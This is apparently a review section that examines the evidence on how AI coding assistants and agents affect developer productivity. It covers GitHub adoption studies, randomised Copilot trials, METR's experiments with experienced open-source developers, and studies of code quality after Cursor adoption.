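The effect of interactive agents also grew between the third and seventh months, which could mean that people were learning or that the tools were improving. To separate the two, the researchers looked only at developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. Their gain fell after the initial excitement, then held steady while Anthropic's leading models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released in late November 2025. Developers who adopted Copilot's autocomplete in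 mid-2022 and used the same underlying model throughout showed no such rise. Better models are therefore the more likely explanation, though the evidence comes from one group of enthusiasts and a few weeks with the newer model.

If that is right, the estimates went out of date quickly. The researchers cut off their analysis in early February 2026, so only people who had adopted an agent by about September 2025 could contribute to the results for weeks 21 to 30. GitHub's annual report on site activity, *Octoverse* (2026), announces new highs in commits and pushes (uploads of commits to GitHub) as developers build with agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub's figures for pull requests that began with an agent's draft. These rose from 17% of pull requests in March to more than 40% in September, when there were 110 million, about six times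 as many as in March. Almost all of that growth came after the study's data end.

### Testing the method on tools without AI

Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two products without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker, to see how much of the effect could come from busy stretches of work. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features for collaboration. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any computer. Docker is a close parallel to Claude Code because the researchers detected both from the first appearance of a particular file in a repository.

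Commits jumped after people adopted GitHub Pro or Docker, then fell back within about five weeks. In the long run, they were 14% higher for GitHub Pro, which could be due to chance, and 23% higher for Docker. Because Docker itself may save developers time, the researchers treat 23% as the most that busy periods could have inflated their results. Subtracting it from the 109% for interactive agents leaves 86%, which is still a large effect.

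The same subtraction removes much more of the estimate for releases. Docker adopters had 12.4% more releases, compared with 20.3% for interactive agents and 10.2% for autocomplete. That leaves about 8% for interactive agents, which could be due to chance, and nothing for autocomplete. These results contradict Demirer and colleagues' statement that the non-AI tools have much smaller effects at every stage. Docker is a harsh test for releases. Developers often set it up because they are getting a program ready to ship, so one would expect releases to rise. But the test doesn't settle whether AI raised releases by 30% or by much less.

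It also casts doubt on the line counts. Docker adopters changed 183% more lines and GitHub Pro subscribers 179% more, not far below the 228% for autocomplete. Docker's gains also shrink from lines to commits to projects, as AI's do. Some of this narrowing must therefore come from the measures, because a person's weekly line count has far more room to grow than the number of projects they work on. The drop from commits to releases is more informative. The gain in releases was about half the gain in commits for Docker, but less than a fifth for interactive agents.

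### More apps, but no more early use

Total activity on GitHub also rose, as expected if so many developers were producing more. The numbers of merged pull requests and new public repositories had grown roughly linearly since 2019. Both rose above that trend from early 2025, pull requests more steeply. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed more than 5% of all public commits.

Demirer and colleagues then looked for the extra software on four platforms that distribute it. Developers had been launching between 30,000 and 50,000 apps a month in Apple's App Store, and by April 2026 they were launching around 100,000. New apps on the Google Play Store fell from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 by mid-2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, but that growth began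 in 2024, before agents were common. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

The researchers measured use by adding up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. On the App Store and Google Play, the totals for 2024 and 2025 were about the same. The total for Chrome extensions continued to fall. The researchers state that use did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, but they present usage results for only three, leaving out SourceForge. On the App Store, twice as many new apps were sharing about the same number of users, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

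Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations but can't decide between them. The first is that the extra apps may be worse. AI makes an app quicker to write, but developers still have to test it, polish it and work out what customers want, and they may now publish ideas they would once have dropped. The second is that the apps may be as good as before, but people may not be finding them because search rankings, recommendations and free time haven't grown to match. In that case the limit is in the market rather than in software development, so better coding or review wouldn't help.

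They also argue that the rising share of unused apps rules out another benefit, that people are finding apps that suit them better. The figures don't rule this out. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that found a modest audience would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users may have switched to apps they liked better, which would not show up in total use.

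Three months is also a short time for an app to catch on, and the totals cover only new apps. If a bank used agents to improve an app it launched in 2019, millions of people might benefit, but the totals would not include them. Because the app-store evidence has no comparison group, it shows only that launches rose as agents spread. Some of the new apps may exist because customers wanted AI products rather than because AI made apps cheaper to write.

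### Work that the study can't see

Public repositories show only a small part of the industry's work. With Microsoft's help, the researchers checked how much their method captured for one tool, GitHub's autonomous agent. In November 2025, the method would have identified 24.2% of the agent's users. The rest used it only in private repositories. The identified users did 72.9% of their work with the agent in public repositories.

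Demirer and colleagues rightly take the second number as a sign that their data are representative of their adopters' work. But it doesn't cover the larger group who never used the agent in public, and who are more likely to be writing software for an employer. Employed developers have managers, deadlines and compulsory reviews, and many can't decide for themselves when to publish. The study also misses most of the software that firms build for internal use.

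Even an accurate count of public work can also overstate how much an agent raises a person's productivity. Suppose a professional programmer starts using Claude Code and now has time for a hobby project in the evenings. Their public GitHub commits could rise from two a week to six, an increase of 200%, while their much larger private output at work rises by 10%.

The researchers' only data on quality are ratings and downloads, which show whether people tried an app and perhaps liked it. They have no data on bugs, security holes or outages. Outsiders can't repeat the whole analysis because part of it depends on Microsoft's confidential records. Demirer and colleagues received funding from a Wharton institute and a Chicago AI programme, and at least one of them has disclosed other relationships that might be relevant. The results don't obviously favour Microsoft, whose interactive agent had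 the smallest effect on commits of the three they compared.

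## Randomised trials of early coding assistants

Many expectations about AI and programming come from three randomised trials of coding assistants. The tools dated from 2022 to 2024 and could only suggest code, mostly as autocomplete. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) describes how quickly agents overtook these assistants. In late 2023, the best AI model resolved about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test made from real GitHub issues. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 could resolve more than 70% of a human-checked set of such tasks.

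The trials are therefore a poor guide to current tools, but people still compare new results with them. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) cites productivity gains of 26% to 56% from controlled experiments. The 56% figure comes from freelancers writing one small program, and the 26% figure comes from developers doing their normal jobs at three companies.

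### Timing a single task

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial held in May and June 2022, just before GitHub released Copilot to the public. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or Microsoft. The researchers hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. The other 50 could search the web and use any other source. Participants had six years' experience on average, and most came from India or Pakistan.

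The task was to write an HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server is a program that receives a browser's request for a page and sends back the page or an error message. This toy version didn't have to connect to a network. It only had to read a request as text and produce the right reply, such as a 404 error if the file didn't exist. Participants could see the 12 automated tests their program had to pass. Timing began when they opened the assignment and ended when their code first passed all 12. They earned $160 if they finished within half an hour, but only $20 if they took more than two and a half hours.

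Participants who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those who finished without it, a saving of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The trial is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but the estimate of how much is rough. The averages also leave out about a quarter of the participants, who never finished.

The 55.8% figure was soon used to argue for Copilot, for example in *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that every later study of a broader group of developers has found a smaller effect.

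One reason to expect a smaller effect elsewhere is that the task suited the tool. Writing a simple web server is a standard exercise, and a model can learn from many published examples. The instructions were complete, and there was almost no existing code to understand. Someone adding a password reset button to a company's website has to work out how the site stores accounts, which other pages depend on the login system, and what should happen when a customer enters an unknown email address.

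Writing code is also only part of a developer's job. Someone who codes for 15 hours of a 40-hour week would save about 8 hours if Copilot cut all of that time by 55.8%. If they spent those hours on the same mix of work, their output would rise by about 26%, provided that nothing else limited it.

Peng and colleagues followed the work only until the code passed automated tests, which in a company usually happens before a colleague reviews it. They did not examine code quality, and nobody used the servers. They called for research on larger, collaborative projects, but also suggested that a gain of this size across all US computing jobs would have a notable effect on economic growth.

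Google ran a similar trial with a more realistic task, described in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). The company recruited 96 of its full-time engineers in June and July 2024. Each received ten unfamiliar files containing 474 lines of code, and had to add a service that recorded messages from a fictional product in Google's storage system. This meant searching the company's code, changing several files that depended on one another, and updating the tests. Half the engineers, chosen at random, used three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to the code around it, and a tool that edits code in response to a written request.

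The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114, a statistically significant saving of 16%. Paradis and colleagues' best estimate, which adjusts for differences such as seniority and daily coding hours, is a saving of 21%, but it is not statistically significant because the confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more. They think the effect was smaller than among Upwork's freelancers mainly because Google's engineers were a less varied group.

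This trial also ended when the code passed its tests. Google engineers normally submit a change for review after that, but in the trial no reviewer had to read the code. Paradis and colleagues did not study code quality either, and they acknowledge a risk of bias because they were evaluating their own company's tools.

### Counting pull requests at three companies

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) measured ordinary work instead of a set exercise. They combined trials of Copilot's autocomplete at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. Developers who used Copilot completed 26.08% more tasks. This main result is the same in the June 2025 draft and the version since published in *Management Science*.

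A "task" here means a pull request. Cui and colleagues argue that the typical size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company, so the number of pull requests is a reasonable measure of work. They describe the pull requests they counted sometimes as "completed" and sometimes as "made", so it is not entirely clear whether a request had to be merged to count. Either way, a change could count as a finished task weeks before any customer saw it.

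The table gives the June 2025 results for each company. The ranges and weights follow from the standard errors, which measure how precise each estimate is.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 | 4,867 |
| Trial period | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | July to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 | |
| Weekly pull requests per developer before the trial | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 | |
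| Effect on pull requests | +27.4% | +17.9% | +54.0% | +26.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | +2% to +53% | −19% to +55% | −30% to +138% | +6% to +46% |
| Effect on commits | +18.3% | −4.5% | no data | +13.6% |
| Weight in the combined estimate for pull requests | 64% | 30% | 6% | |

Even with nearly 5,000 developers, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Output varies greatly from week to week, and most developers open no pull request in a typical week. Many also ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%.

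Cui and colleagues compared all the developers offered Copilot with all those who were not, to avoid comparing keen adopters with everyone else. They then scaled up the difference to allow for developers who never used the tool. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the group offered Copilot made 3.9% more pull requests. The offer raised Copilot use by an average of about 18 percentage points, so the estimated effect on an actual user is about 22%. Scaling up the effect also increases its margin of error. For their main estimate, the researchers used a longer period and gave more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed most in Copilot use.

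The combined figure mostly reflects Microsoft. The manufacturer had more than 60% of the developers but contributes only 6% of the weight, because it gave some teams access just six weeks before others and its result is very imprecise. Of the three results for pull requests, only Microsoft's is statistically significant on its own.

The companies' pull requests differ too. Accenture's developers often change a client's live software, so each pull request goes through several rounds of checks, and a typical developer made one about every eight weeks. An 18% increase there would mean one extra pull request per developer in about 10 months, while a 27% increase at Microsoft would mean roughly one extra a month. Cui and colleagues suggest other reasons for the different effects, including Accenture's wider mix of programming languages and the pressure its managers put on staff to use the tool.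 With only three companies, they could not test these explanations.

Accenture began an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Among those who remained, the estimated effect was a 39% fall in pull requests, which could easily be due to chance. Including this trial would reduce the combined increase from 26.1% to 21.3%. The researchers had not registered an analysis plan in advance, because the companies ran the trials for their own purposes, in collaboration with Microsoft.

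Cui and colleagues also analysed the same developers by difference-in-differences, which didn't rely on random assignment. This gave a combined increase of only 6.2%. The estimate for Microsoft was 7.6%, much lower than in the trial there, while the estimate for Accenture was 52.7%, much higher than in its trial. Noise may explain part of the disagreement, but it is still a reason for caution about studies in which developers or firms choose when to adopt AI.

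### Putting the three results on one scale

The headline figures are not directly comparable, because Peng and colleagues and Paradis and colleagues measured time saved, while Cui and colleagues measured the increase in tasks completed. Taking 55.8% less time per task means completing 126% more tasks in an hour, and taking 21% less time means completing 27% more. The Google result is therefore almost the same as the 26% increase at the three companies, while the result for freelancers is nearly five times as large. *Vibe Coding* describes the company trials as roughly halving the original figure, which understates the difference.

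The freelancers' result could still be consistent with the companies'. For the example developer who codes 15 hours a week, a 55.8% saving in coding time also led to about 26% more output. Cui and colleagues likewise note that coding is only one of a developer's responsibilities.

Other trials and studies also point to a gain, though its size varies. Li and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 29 studies that found an average improvement of 0.33 standard deviations. If output follows a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move the median developer to about the 63rd percentile of developers working without AI.

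### Who gained most

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* highlights larger gains for less experienced developers. At Microsoft, Copilot increased pull requests by 39% among developers with below-median length of service and by 13% among those with longer service. The median was somewhere between two and four years. The increase was 40% for junior staff and 7% for senior staff. But the estimates are so imprecise that chance could account for both differences.

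The evidence is stronger that newer employees were more willing to use Copilot. By the end of the study, 81.6% of them had tried it, compared with 72.1% of longer-serving staff. "Less experienced" here means new to Microsoft, so some of these employees may have programmed elsewhere for many years.

The other two trials don't settle whether less experienced developers gain more. Peng and colleagues also found larger gains for people with less programming experience, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. In Google's trial, senior engineers appeared to gain slightly more, though this could easily be chance. Demirer and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers.

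### After the pull request

Cui and colleagues observed some of what happened after a developer opened a pull request, but only at Microsoft. The share of reviewers who approved each request rose by about 10% among Copilot users, which suggests that the code was no worse. The time from opening a request to merging it fell by 7%, but the confidence interval runs from a 57% fall to a 43% rise, so a serious delay in review could have gone undetected. At Accenture, the share of builds (attempts to turn source code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%, so the effect on quality may have differed between companies.

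None of the three trials followed the work through deployment to release, so a large gain in a trial could occur with little or no change in what a company delivers. Suppose a firm's developers open 26% more pull requests with Copilot, but reviewers can handle only 5% more. The rest will wait, and the number of finished features may barely change. Researchers could then correctly report a 26% gain in pull requests and no gain in resolved issues.

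A fixed release schedule can have the same effect. Cui and colleagues explain that large hardware manufacturers typically combine software updates into planned releases, because they value reliability over rapid change. If the company in their study works this way, more pull requests might add improvements to each release without increasing the number of releases.

Later results fit this pattern. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised releases much less than commits. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms that adopted assistants had 5% more pull requests. This is far below Cui and colleagues' 26%, but it is a firm-wide average. The closest comparison from the trials is the effect of merely being offered Copilot, which was 4.7% across Microsoft and Accenture and not statistically significant.

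A trial could measure delivery directly if whole teams received the tool and the trial ran long enough for them to finish several projects. Assigning individuals, as Accenture did, can hide problems the tool causes for their colleagues. If developers with Copilot send more work to the same reviewers, developers without it may have to wait longer too, and comparing the two groups will not reveal the delay. Microsoft assigned about two thirds of its developers by team, which reduces this risk. But it ended its trial early, after eight months, because developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot.

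## METR's trials with experienced open-source developers

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that they took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025, though they believed that AI had made them faster. METR has since run a second trial, which it considers unreliable, and thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026.

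### How the first trial worked

The 16 developers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split any likely to take more than two hours into smaller ones. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed.

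The developers defined the tasks in advance, so they couldn't appear more productive by splitting their work into more pieces. Splitting work can inflate measured productivity when researchers count pull requests, as Cui and colleagues did in their company trials.

On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of these tasks and its chat in 48%, so the trial tested an early interactive agent as well as a coding assistant. They finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025, when Claude Code was only a preview.

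The developers recorded how long they worked on each task, including any corrections after code review. These times cover more of the work than the measurements in the earlier trials, which either stopped when the code passed tests or counted pull requests. But they leave out the reviewers' time and any time a pull request spent waiting.

### The 19% slowdown

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation, where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed it and 0 if not:

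log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + error

The forecast controls for each task's difficulty. Logarithms turn the effect into a percentage, so a few very long tasks don't dominate the result. The estimated change in time, e^β − 1, was a 19% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

A simple comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown of 34%. Part of the difference is due to chance, because the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

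### What developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it. A developer who believed that AI had saved 20% of the time must have thought the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

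The developers kept track of their time fairly well. For the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by their own records and 25% by the length of the recordings. They misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, which nobody observed. Every survey that asks people how much time AI saves them relies on the same guess, so a reported average saving of 20% could mean a real saving, no effect or a loss.

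The gap of about 40 percentage points in this trial comes from 16 people using unfamiliar tools on familiar code, so researchers can't correct other surveys by subtracting it. METR (2026) knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. The developers did have some sense of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks for which they forecast the biggest time savings. Surveys may therefore be better at showing which kinds of work benefit from AI than how much they benefit.

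The mistaken impression may have arisen partly because working with AI is more pleasant. Domenic, a participant who maintains jsdom, a web browser engine written in JavaScript, found that getting the agent to write repetitive tests felt like a game. It was more engaging than typing them out, but probably no faster. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

### Why AI may have slowed them down

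Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test each explanation properly, so even the five are tentative.

Two of the five factors concern the developers' knowledge. They knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they had most experience with. They also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer explained that a model wouldn't have the information that an odd-looking line had to stay because older versions of the software depended on it.

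Project size was another likely cause, since developers reported that AI changed unrelated parts of the code. The fourth likely cause was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks checking and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it.

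Domenic gives an example of how this lost time could add up. The agent ignored conventions that were visible in neighbouring test files, got stuck on simple formatting errors and needed constant checking. One batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the forecast one hour. A single overrun proves little, though, because forecasts were wrong in both directions with and without AI.

The fifth explanation is overconfidence. Developers could choose not to use AI, so having access to it should not have slowed them down if they had known when it was making their work take longer. They kept using it because they thought it was helping.

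Most of the extra time with AI came before code review, while developers were preparing the pull request. Corrections after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Developers also produced more code on AI-allowed tasks. Becker and colleagues found 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, although the difference was not statistically significant. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, later compared the ten developers who had completed tasks of both kinds and put the ratio between 1.22 and 2.57. Some of the extra lines may have been useful tests or features. A manager counting lines would probably have concluded that AI was raising output, even though the developers were taking longer to finish their tasks.

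### Objections to the first trial

The sample of 16 developers was small, but Becker and colleagues compared each developer's tasks with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers didn't distort the result. They had 246 tasks to compare, and several other ways of calculating the effect gave similar answers. The confidence interval already began at a 2% slowdown, and it became somewhat wider when they allowed for chance in which developers took part as well as in which tasks they did. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore not strong, but there is much stronger evidence that these developers didn't get the 20% saving they believed in.

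The sample was also unusual, because few developers work on a million-line program they have known for five years. Becker and colleagues agree that the result shouldn't be applied to most developers. The result is compatible with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code, which is closer to what Peng and colleagues and Paradis and colleagues tested.

A third objection is that the developers hadn't learned to use Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, though nearly all had experience with chatbots. METR gave them training, and AI slowed those with previous Cursor experience about as much as the rest. Leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. Domenic, who was new to agents, also doubts that inexperience was a major cause.

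The evidence is too thin to show whether long practice with Cursor makes developers faster. The only developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that people might need a lot of practice to benefit. A second developer then told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and the estimated effect for the two together is roughly zero.

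The models were also improving quickly. One participant, who works on the code of the discussion site LessWrong, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that later models were strikingly more capable than those available in February 2025. Becker and colleagues had warned that better models might soon speed up developers even on projects like these.

### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results on 24 February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

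| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. Both estimates from the second trial suggest AI saved time, but both intervals include zero, so neither rules out a small slowdown.

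Readers have misinterpreted these figures in opposite ways. Some posts present the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which Bowley (2026) objects to in *METR's developer productivity research*. *Vibe Coding* describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, although it went from 19% more time to 18% less. METR may have contributed to the confusion by calling the second result "a speedup of -18%".

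### Why METR distrusts the new figures

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. These developers probably expected the most from AI, so losing them makes the average saving look too small.

Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose such a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20. But if the developer submits only the first nine, METR will measure no saving.

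The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse, and so also lowered the estimated time saving, because developers gave up less money by refusing. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut, but it can't separate the two effects because the tools were changing when it cut the pay.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was, and the estimated time saving from AI would again be too small.

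Timing tasks was difficult because developers often did something else while an agent worked. If a developer leaves an agent running for 40 minutes and spends 30 of them on another job, recording all 40 makes AI look slower than it was. But forgetting to record the minutes spent checking on the agent makes AI look faster. METR doesn't say which mistake was more common, so the direction of this bias is unknown.

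Differences in the finished work could also bias the result either way. Some developers said the quality of their code, or the number of tests and documents they produced, depended on whether they had AI. The time figures would understate AI's benefit if it led developers to add useful tests, and overstate it if it led them to accept worse code. Developers also chose different kinds of tasks to suit their agents, and a large time saving on a task they would otherwise have skipped may be worth little.

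METR concludes that the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are only "very weak evidence" of how much larger. It also says the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found that AI made developers 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks where the developers had expected a large benefit. If that pattern extends to the tasks they withheld, the true average is higher. But the average saving could be very large only if the missing tasks were quite unlike even the most promising ones developers submitted.

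METR's view that developers were faster by early 2026 also draws on conversations with participants, but its first trial gives good reason to distrust such accounts. The refusals are stronger evidence, because people turned down paid work rather than give up AI, but they don't prove that AI saved time. Developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down, perhaps because it made the work easier.

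### What METR has published since

The more developers depend on AI, the harder it becomes to run a trial with a comparison group that doesn't use it, as Microsoft had already found with Copilot. METR considered raising pay, shortening trials and giving everyone the same task. It also considered assigning some developers to work with AI on all their tasks and others to work without it. That would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

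METR also tried to measure time savings without a comparison group. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026, using a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as with AI, depending on the person. METR treats these as rough upper limits on the productivity gain. They cover only work that people chose to give to Claude Code, including tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and the model's time estimates were usually longer than people's.

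The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others usually ran only slightly more than one. METR therefore suspects that its trials, in which developers worked on one task at a time, missed some of the gain from running agents in parallel. Domenic had made the same point about the first trial.

In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but METR doubts that the gains were as large as people reported. Its own staff reported smaller increases in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result. In July, Kwa wrote that developers' preference for AI had made it impossible to measure the current effect with a randomised trial.

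The models have also improved since the first trial. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR and found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The tests assessed what models can do, not how much time they save developers, but this progress makes the 19% slowdown a poor guide to current tools.

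METR has not replaced that figure with a newer estimate it trusts. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the pace of research at an AI company, which depends on computing power and many other factors as well as the speed of individual developers.

The latest trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants one of two AI models and gave them all eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, the trial avoided the problem of refusals, but it measured only one model's advantage over another on one task.

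## Studies of projects and firms that adopted coding agents

Developers' reluctance to work without agents has made randomised trials difficult, so researchers now mostly follow companies or open-source projects before and after they adopt a tool. This lets them study many months of work and code quality as well as speed. But they usually stop measuring once code is merged, so they offer less evidence on finished work than Chen and Stratton do.

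### Cursor's agent in companies

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the effect of the agent that the code editor Cursor introduced in November 2024. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article about the study, reports that the data covered 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations. The output estimate comes from only 32 organisations, of which 24 had access to Cursor and eight did not. After the agent became Cursor's default way of generating code, weekly merges at the 24 rose by 39% relative to the other eight.

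Sarkar used difference-in-differences to estimate the 39%, so the figure compares the growth, rather than the levels, of companies that use the agent and companies that don't. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) instead describes it as a gap between the two groups. The estimate is close to the 35.7% rise in pull requests in the November version of the Harvard study, where finished work rose much less.

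According to *Cursor Enterprise Case Studies*, an anonymous critique of the evidence for Cursor, the organisations with access were already using the editor before the agent launched, so they couldn't time the launch to suit a big project of their own. But they had chosen Cursor, and companies keen enough to do that may have been speeding up for other reasons. The comparison group also had only eight companies, so a cancelled project at one of them could change the result noticeably.

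Sarkar found no significant change in the share of merges that developers reverted, or undid, over the following six months. LeadDev adds that the share of bug fixes fell. These findings offer some reassurance about obvious faults. However, the revert rate doesn't count bad code that a team repairs by adding more code, and code that works but is hard to change may cause no trouble for a year.

Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that an extra 6.6 years of experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate for the agent's code, whereas less experienced developers accept more autocomplete suggestions. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan before any code, which may have brought the result closer to what they wanted. But acceptance is a poor measure of benefit. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, possibly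 because designers were less able to spot its faults.

### A short burst of speed and a more complex program

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found a much briefer gain in open-source projects. The researchers searched GitHub for the files in which developers give Cursor standing instructions, and dated each project's adoption from the first commit of such a file. Their sample was 806 projects, each starred (bookmarked) by at least ten GitHub users. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and the median project had three contributors.

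The comparison group consisted of 1,380 projects with no sign of Cursor, which used the same main programming language and had similar activity over the previous six months. To estimate what the adopters would have done without Cursor, the researchers fitted this model to months in which projects had not adopted it:

expected outcome = μ + λ + Γ·Z

Here μ is the project's usual level, and λ is the change that month across all projects. Z is a set of characteristics such as the project's age, number of contributors and lines of code, and Γ is the weight on each. The effect of Cursor is the average gap between what adopters did and what the model predicts.

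Projects made 55% more commits than expected in the first month after adoption and 14.5% more in the second. Lines added peaked at nearly four times the expected number. After two months, neither measure was clearly above the expected level. Over the whole period, lines added rose by an average of 29% and commits by 3%, though the rise in commits could easily be due to chance.

The effects on the code itself lasted. He and colleagues scanned the code with SonarQube, a program that looks for possible faults without running the code. The number of warnings rose by 30%, though some warnings are false alarms. SonarQube's score for cognitive complexity, which estimates how hard code is to understand, rose by 42%. Nested conditions raise this score, so for the password reset button, a check for an expired link inside three other checks would score higher than four checks in a row.

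A single burst of new code can leave a project's complexity higher long afterward, even if the code doesn't keep getting worse. Commits and lines added measure a month's activity, while warnings and complexity are totals for the whole program. Suppose a project normally adds 1,000 lines a month, adds 3,800 in the month it adopts Cursor, and then goes back to 1,000. A year later it still has 2,800 more lines than it would have had otherwise, along with any complexity they brought.

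The main estimates adjust for the number of lines of code, and He and colleagues examined the role of program size further in a second model that also accounts for each project's recent history. In that model, growth in program size explained most of the change in both warnings and complexity. Cursor had no significant effect of its own on warnings, but it raised complexity by about 9% compared with similar projects with similar growth. The evidence that Cursor's code was harder to understand is therefore stronger than the evidence that it had more faults for its size.

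The researchers argue that complexity then slows a project down, because developers must work through more difficult code to make changes. In their model, more complex projects added fewer lines the following month. But complexity would have to increase by about 300% to cancel the boost from Cursor, far more than the 42% they observed. They therefore suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

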